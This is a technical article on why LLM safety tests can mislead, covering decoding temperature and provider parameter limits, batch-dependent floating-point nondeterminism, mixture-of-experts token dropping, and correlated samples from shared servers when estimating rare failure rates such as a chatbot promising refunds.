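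Their program follows each token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It abandons a path when the path's total probability falls below 0.0001 or its length reaches 20 tokens. For any property that only a finished plan can satisfy, this gives a certified interval:

P(kept) ≤ P(true) ≤ P(kept) + P(discarded)

The lower limit holds because the program keeps only real paths, each with its real probability. The upper limit is calculated as if everything it discarded would have satisfied the property.

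For the version trained on 15% of the parts, which had a perfect test score, the program found complete plans with an average total probability of 0.907 at T = 1 and discarded the other 0.093. The program didn't follow the discarded paths far enough to check whether their plans were wrong, so the 0.093 is not an error rate. For the version trained on 70% of the parts, the interval runs from 0.974 to 1. Lowering the token probability cutoff to 0.01% recovered another 0.6 percentage points, all of it in complete plans, but the program still discarded 1.9%.

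An upper bound on the probability of failure has to count the discarded probability as failure. Spieker and colleagues checked whether plans put shaping before finishing, the conventional order. From the 10% version upwards, they found no misordered plans among the kept paths. For the 15% version, though, this shows only that misordered plans have an average probability of at most 9.3%. A sample as large as the shop's with no misordered plans would give a far tighter bound.

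They also repeated the analysis at five temperatures and counted the parts for which a correctly ordered plan had a probability of at least 0.9. For the 30% and 70% versions, at least 97% of parts met this threshold at T = 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3. They call T ≤ 1.0 the "certified safe envelope", which overstates the evidence because they tested only three temperatures in that range. The drop at 1.3 is also ambiguous, because higher temperatures push more probability below the 0.5% cutoff. This reduces the probability the program can certify, even if the plans stay in order.

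Temperature also decides whether sampling improves on greedy decoding. For the version trained on only 1% of the parts, greedy decoding gives the correct plan 47% of the time. Spieker and colleagues calculated the chance that ten sampled plans include a good one:

| Temperature | At least one correct plan in ten | At least one correctly ordered plan in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
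| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The calculation uses 1 − (1 − P)¹⁰ for each part, which assumes the draws are independent. The middle column is also optimistic in practice, because a program can check the order without knowing the answer, but picking the correct plan out of ten requires knowing it.

The exact approach gives much wider bounds on a larger model. Spieker and colleagues applied it to a generator of chemical formulas with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, and building one chain took eight minutes on average. For the 90 prompts that yielded at least one valid molecule, complete formulas had an average total probability of 0.248, and chemically valid ones 0.084. The certified interval for validity could therefore run from 0.08 to about 0.84.

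For chat models, *Stochastic CHAOS* concludes that deterministic runs systematically underestimate the risk of rare, dangerous completions. This holds when the failure is not the model's most likely output. If the top token in the three-token example were harmful, greedy decoding would fail every time, while sampling at T = 1 would fail 88% of the time.

### Which settings can a customer still choose?

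Anthropic has restricted its customers' use of these settings in stages. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 state that Claude Opus 4.1 does not accept temperature and top-p in the same request, and Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), restricted them further. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer reported that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k now returned error 400 (invalid request).

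The restriction also applies to current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit all three parameters and warns that some values return error 400. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work. LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to many providers, documents the error for non-default temperature or top-p on Claude Fable 5.1.

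Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts the sampling parameters. According to a November 2026 release note, its answers might not carry Anthropic's text watermark if a request sets these parameters to non-default values. The watermark may itself be a decoding setting, since many text watermarks use a secret key to bias the choice of tokens.

OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, instead says it will ignore the three parameters on Opus 4.7, where it lists them as unsupported. For Claude Sonnet 5, it adds that the request will still succeed. Both accounts can be true if OpenRouter removes the parameters before forwarding a request. A temperature that causes an error when sent directly to Anthropic would then have no visible effect through OpenRouter.

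Google's documentation is more permissive, at least for one older model. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.0, and an earlier edition of the page describes answers at that setting as "mostly deterministic". According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI has offered a seed and an identifier for the serving configuration, but neither shows whether a particular OpenAI model lets customers set the temperature.

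### What a tester can verify

A tester who runs an open-weight model can obtain a separate verdict for each combination of settings. When an endpoint accepts these settings, the tester should send them explicitly, because intermediaries may fill in missing values. OpenRouter's *Parameters*, for example, lists a default temperature of 1.0.

If an endpoint rejects decoding settings, the shop can test the model only at the provider's defaults. This prevents the shop from testing at one temperature and deploying at another, which is an advantage, but the shop also can't look for a safer temperature or repeat the greedy tests that Eshra and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nor can it calculate the sensitivity, because the request options in Anthropic's *메시지 생성* ("Creating a message") include no way to obtain token probabilities. They don't include a seed either.

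Anthropic's customers can still change the distribution by requiring an output format or by setting an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The default effort is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and high on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns that a request without an explicit level runs one level higher after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and that the difference shows up only in cost, speed and results. The shop should fix the level and record it with the verdict.

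Test results are most likely to mislead when an endpoint silently ignores the decoding settings. Testers who think they used temperature zero may have used the default. If they try five temperatures, they get five samples from the same distribution and may conclude that the model is safe at all five temperatures.

A tester can check whether an endpoint applies the temperature setting by using a prompt with two common one-word answers, say with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.2, the softmax would raise the first to about 88%. With 100 answers at each setting, the expected counts of the first answer are 60 and 88, a gap far larger than chance would normally produce. If the counts match, the endpoint is probably not applying the temperature. The exact figures hold only for a model that answers immediately, because a model that reasons first makes many random choices before it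 gives its answer.

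## Why does the same prompt give different answers at temperature zero?

Temperature zero (greedy decoding) removes the random draw, so a model with fixed weights should give one answer to each prompt. On a shared server it often gives several, because the server adds the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer can then change.

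### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

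Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the order of addition can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves it at 1, because each is less than half the gap between those two numbers. Adding the small numbers together first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

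### How the server's load changes the order

To generate each token, the model multiplies its current values by large tables of weights, and each result is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor divides these sums among its cores in a way that depends on how many tokens it is processing at once.

Servers merge waiting requests into one batch, so the batch size depends on the load. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, and each core can add its sums from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then add the partial totals, which changes the order of addition.

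*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which a table of 1,024 by 1,024 results, cut into the usual blocks of 128 by 128, yields only 64 blocks. The processor used in the *LLM-42* experiments (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has 114 cores, so 50 would sit idle unless the software split the sums. Small batches can also lead the software to pick different hardware instructions, which may add the numbers in another order.

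### From a small shift to a different answer

The rounding differences pass through the model's layers to the logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much these differences change the gap between the two highest logits. They ran the same text through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, once alone and once in a batch of 32. In BF16, about half of the changes in the gap were exactly zero, because the differences were too small to survive rounding. The smallest change above zero was 0.0625, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 8 and 16.

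A shift of that size can change the top token only if the top two are almost tied. In a run with FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05. On another graphics processor, the researchers counted 320 changes in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a swap. In one run, their model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit gap was 0.125 in the first run and zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so one rounding step in one logit would be enough to explain the change.

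Swaps are rare at any single token, but a whole answer often contains at least one. *MarginGate* (2026) compares answers from different batch sizes and counts a swap only if the text before it still matches. For five models, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of one model's answers to school mathematics problems changed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so a swap rate of about 0.65% per token would produce that share.

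After a swap changes one token, the model continues from a different text, and the two answers rarely line up again. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second, generating 512-token answers. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first mismatch, but most had almost no matching tokens between the first mismatch and the second.

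### Concurrent threads or changing batches?

In many explanations, the cause of this behaviour is the processor's parallelism. If thousands of threads each add their result to a shared total as they finish, the order of addition can vary between runs, and the same program can give different results on identical inputs. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling, and Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, list it among the causes.

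Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects this explanation for language models. Atomic adds, which add numbers to a shared total in the order they arrive, make results depend on timing, but the software that computes a model's answers normally avoids them. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits every time. It then computed one row of a product on its own and again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed, though each stays the same whenever its calculation is repeated.

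On this account, a server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers. The shop's answers vary because other customers' requests change the batch. The earlier equation for a served model assumes this account is correct, because it puts all of this variation in the serving state B and none in the function F.

Replacing the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which always add in the same order, removes the variation. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that sending the same requests in a different order flipped some graded answers under standard kernels but none under batch-invariant ones. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a fixed order of addition would also remove any effect of thread timing.

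A better test is to repeat an identical batch with the standard kernels. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice as a control and found no swaps in any valid run. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 also gave exactly the same statistics, including the number of swaps. This would be expected if the software used the same order of addition for all three sizes, but a strange coincidence if thread timing were responsible. The batch explanation is therefore much better supported, although these controls covered mostly small models on a single processor.

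Xin and colleagues later found that making every kernel add in a fixed order is not always enough, because the serving software still chooses which kernel to run, and with what parameters, based on the batch. In one case, two versions of an attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 token probabilities, while in another, 18 configurations of the kernel for a mixture-of-experts model agreed to the last bit. Engineers can't tell these cases apart from the source code, so they have to measure the agreement or fix the choice of kernel and parameters.

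If batching causes the differences, a repeat test can also easily mislead. When the shop sends its prompt 100 times at a quiet hour, every request may run in the same kind of batch and return the same answer, while customers at midday get different answers. The effect also depends on the length of the text. At 512 tokens, the model Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested showed no shift in batches of 8, 16 or 32. At 384 tokens, more than half of the positions shifted in batches of 8 and 16, but none shifted in a batch of 32.

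### Attention, caches and communication between processors

For each new token, attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in another long sum. The model generates only one token at a time for each request, so there is little work to share among the cores unless the software splits that sum. The software might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 on a quiet server, and into fewer, longer parts on a busy one, where other requests occupy the cores.

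A prefix cache stores the intermediate results for text the server has already processed, such as the shop's standing instructions. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens and a request has 128 tokens. Processing them all at once takes four blocks. If 80 are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48, so the grouping changes. The cache may no longer hold the 80 tokens if nobody has sent the same instructions recently. Servers also cut long prompts into chunks to fit them around other work, which changes the grouping too.

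Large models run on several processors, which each compute part of a sum and combine their parts in an operation called an all-reduce. In the ring version, the partial results pass around a circle of processors, and the order in which a token's numbers are added depends on the token's position in the batch. Gond and colleagues list a tree version that avoids this under particular settings. But Xin and colleagues found that the serving software chooses the all-reduce method based on the amount of data in the batch, so a server may use a different method when it is busy than when it is quiet.

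### When other requests change the computation itself

In all of these cases the server calculates the same mathematical function and only the rounding differs. Some mixture-of-experts models are different. These models replace some of their layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. To spread the work evenly, the designers may limit how many tokens each expert accepts. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) notes that how a request is processed then no longer depends on that request alone.

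*Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines each expert's token limit as C = γN̄, where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a chosen factor. If a batch has 80 tokens and the layer sends each token to one of 8 experts, the average is 10 tokens per expert, and with γ = 1.2 the limit is 12. If 15 tokens are routed to the same expert, three exceed the limit. The server may reject the last three or three chosen at random.

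*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) explains that a token gets no expert processing in a layer if all its chosen experts are full. So if three words in another customer's message fill the expert, a word in the shop's prompt may skip it. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes the same problem within a single text. A passage with many line breaks can fill the expert that handles them, and the model then drops later tokens routed to that expert.

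Skipping an expert can change the logits far more than rounding does, and calculating in FP32 would not help. In some designs, each expert chooses which tokens it processes, so some tokens may be picked by none. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* reports that with 100 to 1,000 such experts, the share of unpicked tokens could rise above 40% in some layers.

Designers can avoid dropping tokens by raising each expert's token limit, but in one example in *MegaBlocks* (2022) this more than doubled the arithmetic in the expert layers. Some mixture-of-experts servers don't drop tokens. Xin and colleagues made the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, completely independent of the batch by controlling the kernels alone, which would have been impossible if the server had been dropping tokens according to what else was in the batch. An outside customer usually can't tell whether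 the server for a closed model drops tokens.

Number formats can have a similar effect. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit formats use a single scale for the whole batch. A large value in someone else's request can then change how coarsely the server rounds the numbers it computes for the shop's request.

### How much do the answers change?

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, it got the same answer all 1,000 times.

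Queens is part of New York City, so the first split didn't make any answer wrong. The number of distinct answers shows how much the wording varies, but the shop needs to know how often that variation changes whether its property holds. A property such as "gives the correct year of birth" would have had the same value in all 1,000 answers at the first split.

The experiment by Xin and colleagues described earlier measured changes in both the text and the final number. Across the three loads, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 60% of the 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but its final number changed on only 33 (2.5%). Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar gap. Most rewording leaves the final number unchanged, at least in short answers to problems that the models solve about 94% of the time.

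Yuan and colleagues found larger effects in models that reason at length before answering. They tested four models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The standard deviation of its answer length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

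The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 is less alarming than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems. If a fresh coin toss had decided whether each answer was right in each configuration, the standard deviation would have been about 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. So a small test can give quite different scores on different hardware, even with the same model and decoding settings.

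Precision has a large effect on how often answers differ. On MATH500, more than 90% of that model's answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. *Exact on Paper* reports that storing the attention cache in an 8-bit format flipped 3.91% of graded answers even with batch-invariant kernels. These flips come from coarser rounding, which the kernels' fixed order of addition can't undo.

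Studies disagree about whether larger batches increase variation. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more as the batch grew from 2 to 16, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift differed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. They may disagree partly because they made different comparisons: Fu and colleagues placed each prompt in batches with other questions, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of processors, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch size with a batch of one. There is no good reason to assume that answers are steadier during quiet hours or busy ones.

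### What happens above temperature zero?

Greedy decoding turns a small shift in a logit into an all-or-nothing change in a token's probability. Suppose two tokens are tied and one logit rises by 0.0625. At T = 0 that token's probability becomes 1, whereas at T = 1 it rises only from 0.5 to 0.516. At a low temperature such as T = 0.1, the softmax multiplies the shift by ten, so the probability rises to 0.65.

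Fu and colleagues measured these probability changes. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, 50 times per configuration, and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged. The highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.0001 for about 90% of these tokens, but by as much as 0.05 for roughly 1%.

The large changes occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits shifted by similar amounts everywhere. This is because, under the softmax at T = 1, a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 0.5 and nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1. This also makes the 90% figure less informative, because most of the ten most likely tokens at any step have probabilities close to zero.

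For rare failures, the relative change matters more than the absolute one. Suppose a refund promise depends on one token with a probability of 0.001. Raising its logit by 0.0625 increases that probability by about 6%, to about 0.00106. This increase alone would change the shop's verdict only if the model were already very close to the limit.

An answer has many tokens, however, and the changes can add up. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let P and Q be the distributions of whole answers under two serving states, and let dₜ be the distance between their next-token distributions after a given prefix at step t. Then

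TV(P, Q) ≤ E[d₁] + E[d₂] + … + E[dₙ]

where each expectation averages over the prefixes that P produces, and n is the maximum length of an answer.

The bound follows from comparing two servers that answer the same prompt, one in each serving state. While their texts agree, we can pair their random draws so that they choose different tokens at step t with probability exactly dₜ. With only two possible tokens, giving both servers the same random number does this, as in the earlier example where rounding slightly moves a boundary. The probability that the texts first differ at step t is therefore at most E[dₜ], and the probability that they ever differ is at most the sum of E[dₜ] over all steps. The servers can differ on whether they promise a refund only if their texts differ, so the probability of a refund promise differs between the two states by at most that sum.

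With an average distance of 0.0001 per token and 1,000 tokens, the ceiling is 0.1, which is 100 times the failure rate the shop allows. To guarantee that the failure rate changes by no more than 0.0001, the average distance per token would have to be at most one in ten million.

Even 0.0001 per step may be too low for BF16. The distance between two token distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If 1% of the ten most likely tokens vary by 0.05, as Fu and colleagues report, they alone contribute about 0.0025 per step. The 0.05 is a range over 50 runs, which overstates the difference between two typical runs, but even a quarter of 0.0025 would put the ceiling at about 0.6 for 1,000 tokens.

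Measured effects on the properties that people test are far below such ceilings. Yuan and colleagues repeated their experiment at a temperature of 0.7, with six combinations of batch size and number of processors. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of each model's average accuracy in BF16 was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on MATH500, with four answers per problem, and 0.2 to 0.9 points on AIME'24, with 64 answers per problem.

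Yuan and colleagues attribute this spread largely to limited numerical precision, but the spread doesn't show that the model's true accuracy changed. In FP32, one model's AIME'24 score was the same in all six combinations, which suggests that the runs reused the same random seeds. Even with the same seeds, rounding can make two runs choose different tokens, after which they continue as if they were fresh samples. Scores from fresh samples of this size would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of up to about 1.1 points, even if the model were equally accurate on every server.

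The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 fit this explanation. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy in BF16 fell from 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem to 0.4 with 64. Sampling noise shrinks as the number of answers grows, but a real difference in accuracy between servers would remain.

The ceiling is so much higher than the measured effects because it is calculated as if every change of wording could be a failure and all the changes pushed in the same direction. Rounding pushes some answers towards a refund promise and others away from it, so much of the effect probably cancels out. But a cap on the failure rate has to allow for the worst case. Accuracy scores that are uncertain by half a point cannot rule out a change of 0.1 points, which is the shop's entire allowance.

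## Are repeated answers from a shared server independent samples?

Repeated answers are independent only if nothing that affects them lasts from one request to the next. Fresh random draws keep the answers independent while the serving state is fixed. But if several requests share a state, and some states produce failures more often than others, one answer helps predict the next.

The two replicas described earlier, which promise refunds in 1 of 2,000 and 1 of 200 answers, show the size of the effect. If a coin toss assigns the shop to one of them for a whole session, the first answer has a 0.00275 chance of containing a refund promise. If it does contain one, the shop has a 91% chance of being on the worse replica, and the chance that the second answer also contains one rises to 0.0046.

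Testers often use "independent" in a weaker sense than statistical independence. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) ran each of its methods 100 times on one task and explains that the runs are independent only in the sense that they were separate API calls (requests sent by a program) with no shared session. This prevents one answer from influencing the next through the conversation, but something on the server could still affect several answers.

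### How calls come to share a serving state

Fifty calls sent at the same moment reach the server under the same load, and it may process some of them in the same batch. Waiting briefly between calls does not help much, because load persists. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), requests for most models arrived in bursts, and for many of these models busy periods tended to follow busy periods. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about bird flu, left 60 seconds between repeated calls. At that pace, the 30 calls for one prompt take about half an hour and could easily all fall within a single busy or quiet period.

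Routing can also keep a test on one machine. OpenAI says it routes requests by each machine's load and by a hash, a short code computed from the first tokens of the prompt. Copies of one prompt have the same hash, so they tend to go to the same machine, although traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to others. At 15 requests per minute, the shop's 2,995 calls would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and one machine might answer most of them. Intermediaries can have the same effect. OpenRouter's *prompt caching* describes "provider sticky routing", which sends later requests for a model to the provider that served an earlier cached request.

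Repeated seeds cause a different kind of dependence, which spreading the calls over a month would not remove. If the shop uses seeds 1 to 50 in each of 60 bursts, a batch-invariant server returns only 50 separate samples, each repeated 60 times.

### Cached computation and cached answers

The prompt cache that OpenAI describes stores intermediate results for a prompt's prefix, so the model still generates a new answer for each call. At a positive temperature, every call uses fresh random draws. The calls share any rounding errors in the cached results, but these should barely change the distribution of answers.

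The available measurements support this, although they also show that caching changes individual answers. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared greedy decoding with and without a cache in FP16, and the texts diverged for every model and input tested. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) continued 200 partly answered science questions from two caches of the same text, one built token by token and the other in a single pass. In BF16, the continuations differed in 166 cases and the final answers in 49. In 20 of those 49 cases, one answer was right and the other wrong, but the differences nearly cancelled out, with 93 correct answers from one cache and 95 from the other. In FP32, none of the 200 continuations differed. *KVShareArena* (2026) found no significant difference in quality between reusing a cached prefix and recomputing it. None of these tests is precise enough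 to exclude a change of 0.1 percentage points, which is the shop's whole allowance.

A cache of whole answers is much more serious, because a stored answer is a copy of an earlier sample and adds no information. To save money, some programs that sit between a customer and a model store each complete answer and return it when the same request arrives again. Testing software sometimes does this too. If the cache keeps answers for ten minutes and the shop sends a burst of 50 identical requests every hour, the shop gets one new sample per burst.

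The shop should turn such a cache off before testing. Deleting repeated texts afterwards would bias the estimate, because separate samples can produce the same short answer, such as "No, sorry", many times. Response identifiers and creation times, where the endpoint provides them, are a better way to identify cached answers.

### How much is a correlated sample worth?

Suppose the shop makes n runs in bursts of m. Each outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p), any two outcomes in the same burst have correlation ρ, and different bursts are independent. The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances. Each run also shares its burst with m − 1 others, which gives n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

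Var(p̂) = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 3,000 runs in bursts of 50 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The runs estimate the long-run rate about as precisely as 508 independent runs would, and the standard error is 2.4 times the value given by the usual formula. For the cached answers above, ρ = 1, so the design effect is 50 and the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 60 independent ones.

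If all the runs form one cluster, m = n. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for this case. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, however many runs the tester makes.

A correlation of 0.1 means very different things for common and rare outcomes. If the runs in a burst are independent given the serving state, their covariance equals the variance of the failure rate between bursts, so

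ρ = Var(burst failure rate) / [p(1 − p)]

For an outcome with p = 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 could come from bursts with rates of about 0.34 and 0.66. For p = 0.001, the same correlation would require something like 99 bursts in 100 that never fail and one that fails 10% of the time. Rounding differences are unlikely to produce that pattern, but a broken replica could.

Even a tiny correlation matters if the clusters are large. The two replicas in the earlier example give ρ = 0.0018, which would have little effect in bursts of 50. But if all 2,995 of the shop's runs go to one replica, the design effect is 6.5 and the sample is equivalent to about 459 independent runs.

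The effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate, and it does not carry over exactly to the zero-failure bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls putting n_eff into a binomial formula a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between clusters according to a beta distribution. For p = 0.001 and 3,000 runs in bursts of 50, the chance of a clean record is:

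| Assumption | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 5% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 35% |
| One burst in 100 fails 10% of the time, ρ ≈ 0.1 | 55% |
| Binomial formula with 508 runs | 60% |

The risk of a false pass is far above the 5% the shop accepted in all three correlated calculations. The three results differ, so p and ρ are not enough to calculate the risk exactly. The shop would also need to know whether failures are spread over many bursts or concentrated in a few.

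### A test that misses the faulty replica

Suppose 16% of a provider's traffic goes to a faulty replica that promises refunds in 1% of its answers, and the other replicas never promise them. (Anthropic had a routing fault broadly like this in 2025.) The overall rate is 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016, which exceeds the shop's limit of 0.001.

If the provider chose a replica independently for each request, 2,995 runs would have a 0.8% chance of producing no failures. If it keeps the whole test on one replica, the chance is 84%, because healthy replicas never fail. After a test with no failures, the shop would report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, so under this routing it would make that false claim in 84% of tests.

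A two-sided interval with nominal 95% coverage does even worse, because it almost never contains the long-run rate of 0.0016. It runs from 0 to about 0.0012 on a healthy replica and lies around 0.01 on the faulty one. Adding runs to the same session only narrows each interval around the wrong value.

The shop can't detect the problem from its clean record either, because a long series of successes from one healthy replica looks exactly like a long series of successes from a good model. It needs more sessions. Assuming the provider routes each session independently, the following designs have at least a 95% chance of catching a failure:

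| Calls per session | Sessions | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,871 | 1,871 |
| 10 | 195 | 1,950 |
| 50 | 46 | 2,300 |
| 299 | 19 | 5,681 |

Sessions of ten calls require only 4% more calls in total than single-call sessions. With fewer than 18 sessions, no number of calls is enough, because the chance that every session reaches a healthy replica is above 5%.

### Temperature zero

In the extreme case, one prompt is repeated under greedy decoding with a fixed serving state. Every run then returns the same answer, so ρ = 1 and thousands of runs provide no more information than one. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, got 1,000 identical answers using batch-invariant kernels. If the answer is acceptable, the zero-failure formula would give a very low failure rate based on a single text.

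Any randomness then has to come from elsewhere. The tester can draw prompts at random from customers' messages and send each one once, as in the tests by Eshra and colleagues. The failure rate is then the share of prompts whose fixed answer fails, and the tester controls whether the draws are independent. Alternatively, the tester can rely on variation in the serving state. In that case, the failure rate is the share of requests processed in a state where the answer fails, and the runs are only as independent as the states are.

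Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, as some testers do. In the paper's example with true-or-false questions, the model's chance of answering correctly at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of a question's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of question and 1/6 from the random draw. Averaging K answers per question reduces the total to 1/12 + 1/(6K), so four answers halve it. At T = 0, each question is always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the choice of question, so repeating questions can't reduce it.

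### What correlations have researchers measured?

Most published correlations come from questions that resemble each other, not from shared servers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each. The correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth one to two independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, derives about 45 questions from each rule and reports an average correlation of 0.90 among questions from the same rule. Allowing for this correlation widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

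Those correlations matter when a tester estimates a failure rate over many prompts. They do not apply to the shop's test of a single prompt, where p is defined for that prompt and only the server can make the runs correlated.

Direct measurements of correlation between API calls are scarce. The closest is in Tschisgale and Wulff's *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, at temperature 1, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. They attribute 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, and suggest that providers may reduce quality when servers are busy.

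The evidence for these cycles is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff checked nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four should stand out by luck, and they found six. The spread of the averages is also about what independent calls would produce. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the average of ten independent scores would have a variance of 0.260²/10 ≈ 0.0068. The power and percentage figures they report imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. If shared cycles explained a fifth of the variance of the averages, that variance would be about 0.0083.

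The implied correlation within a group of ten calls is roughly 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.012. For bursts of 50, the design effect would be around 1.1 and probably no more than 1.7. This is reassuring for ordinary properties of that model, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, because a replica that fails 1% of the time would hardly change an average score of 0.63.

Other observations are even less direct. *GardenBench* (2026) tested models daily over two weeks in August 2026. Scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro fluctuated widely, while Claude Opus 5 was fairly stable. Daily samples always vary somewhat, so this alone does not show that the models' true accuracy changed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a physics analysis over five days. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because of lower load, but average results stayed relatively stable.

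### Spreading the calls

The simplest remedy is to keep clusters small by spreading calls over time. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend sampling over at least one full week. This is sensible even if the cycles they report turn out to be noise, because load does vary over the week. For the shop, 2,995 calls in a week means one call every 202 seconds. Neighbouring calls may still share a load level or a machine, but the test covers many more serving states than it would in an afternoon. However, a longer test gives the provider more time to change the model while it is running.

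Using several accounts and regions can also help. OpenAI's caches don't cross organisations or processing regions, so calls from different accounts are less likely to reach the same machine. For OpenAI models before GPT-5.6, the tester can vary a cache key that influences routing within one account.

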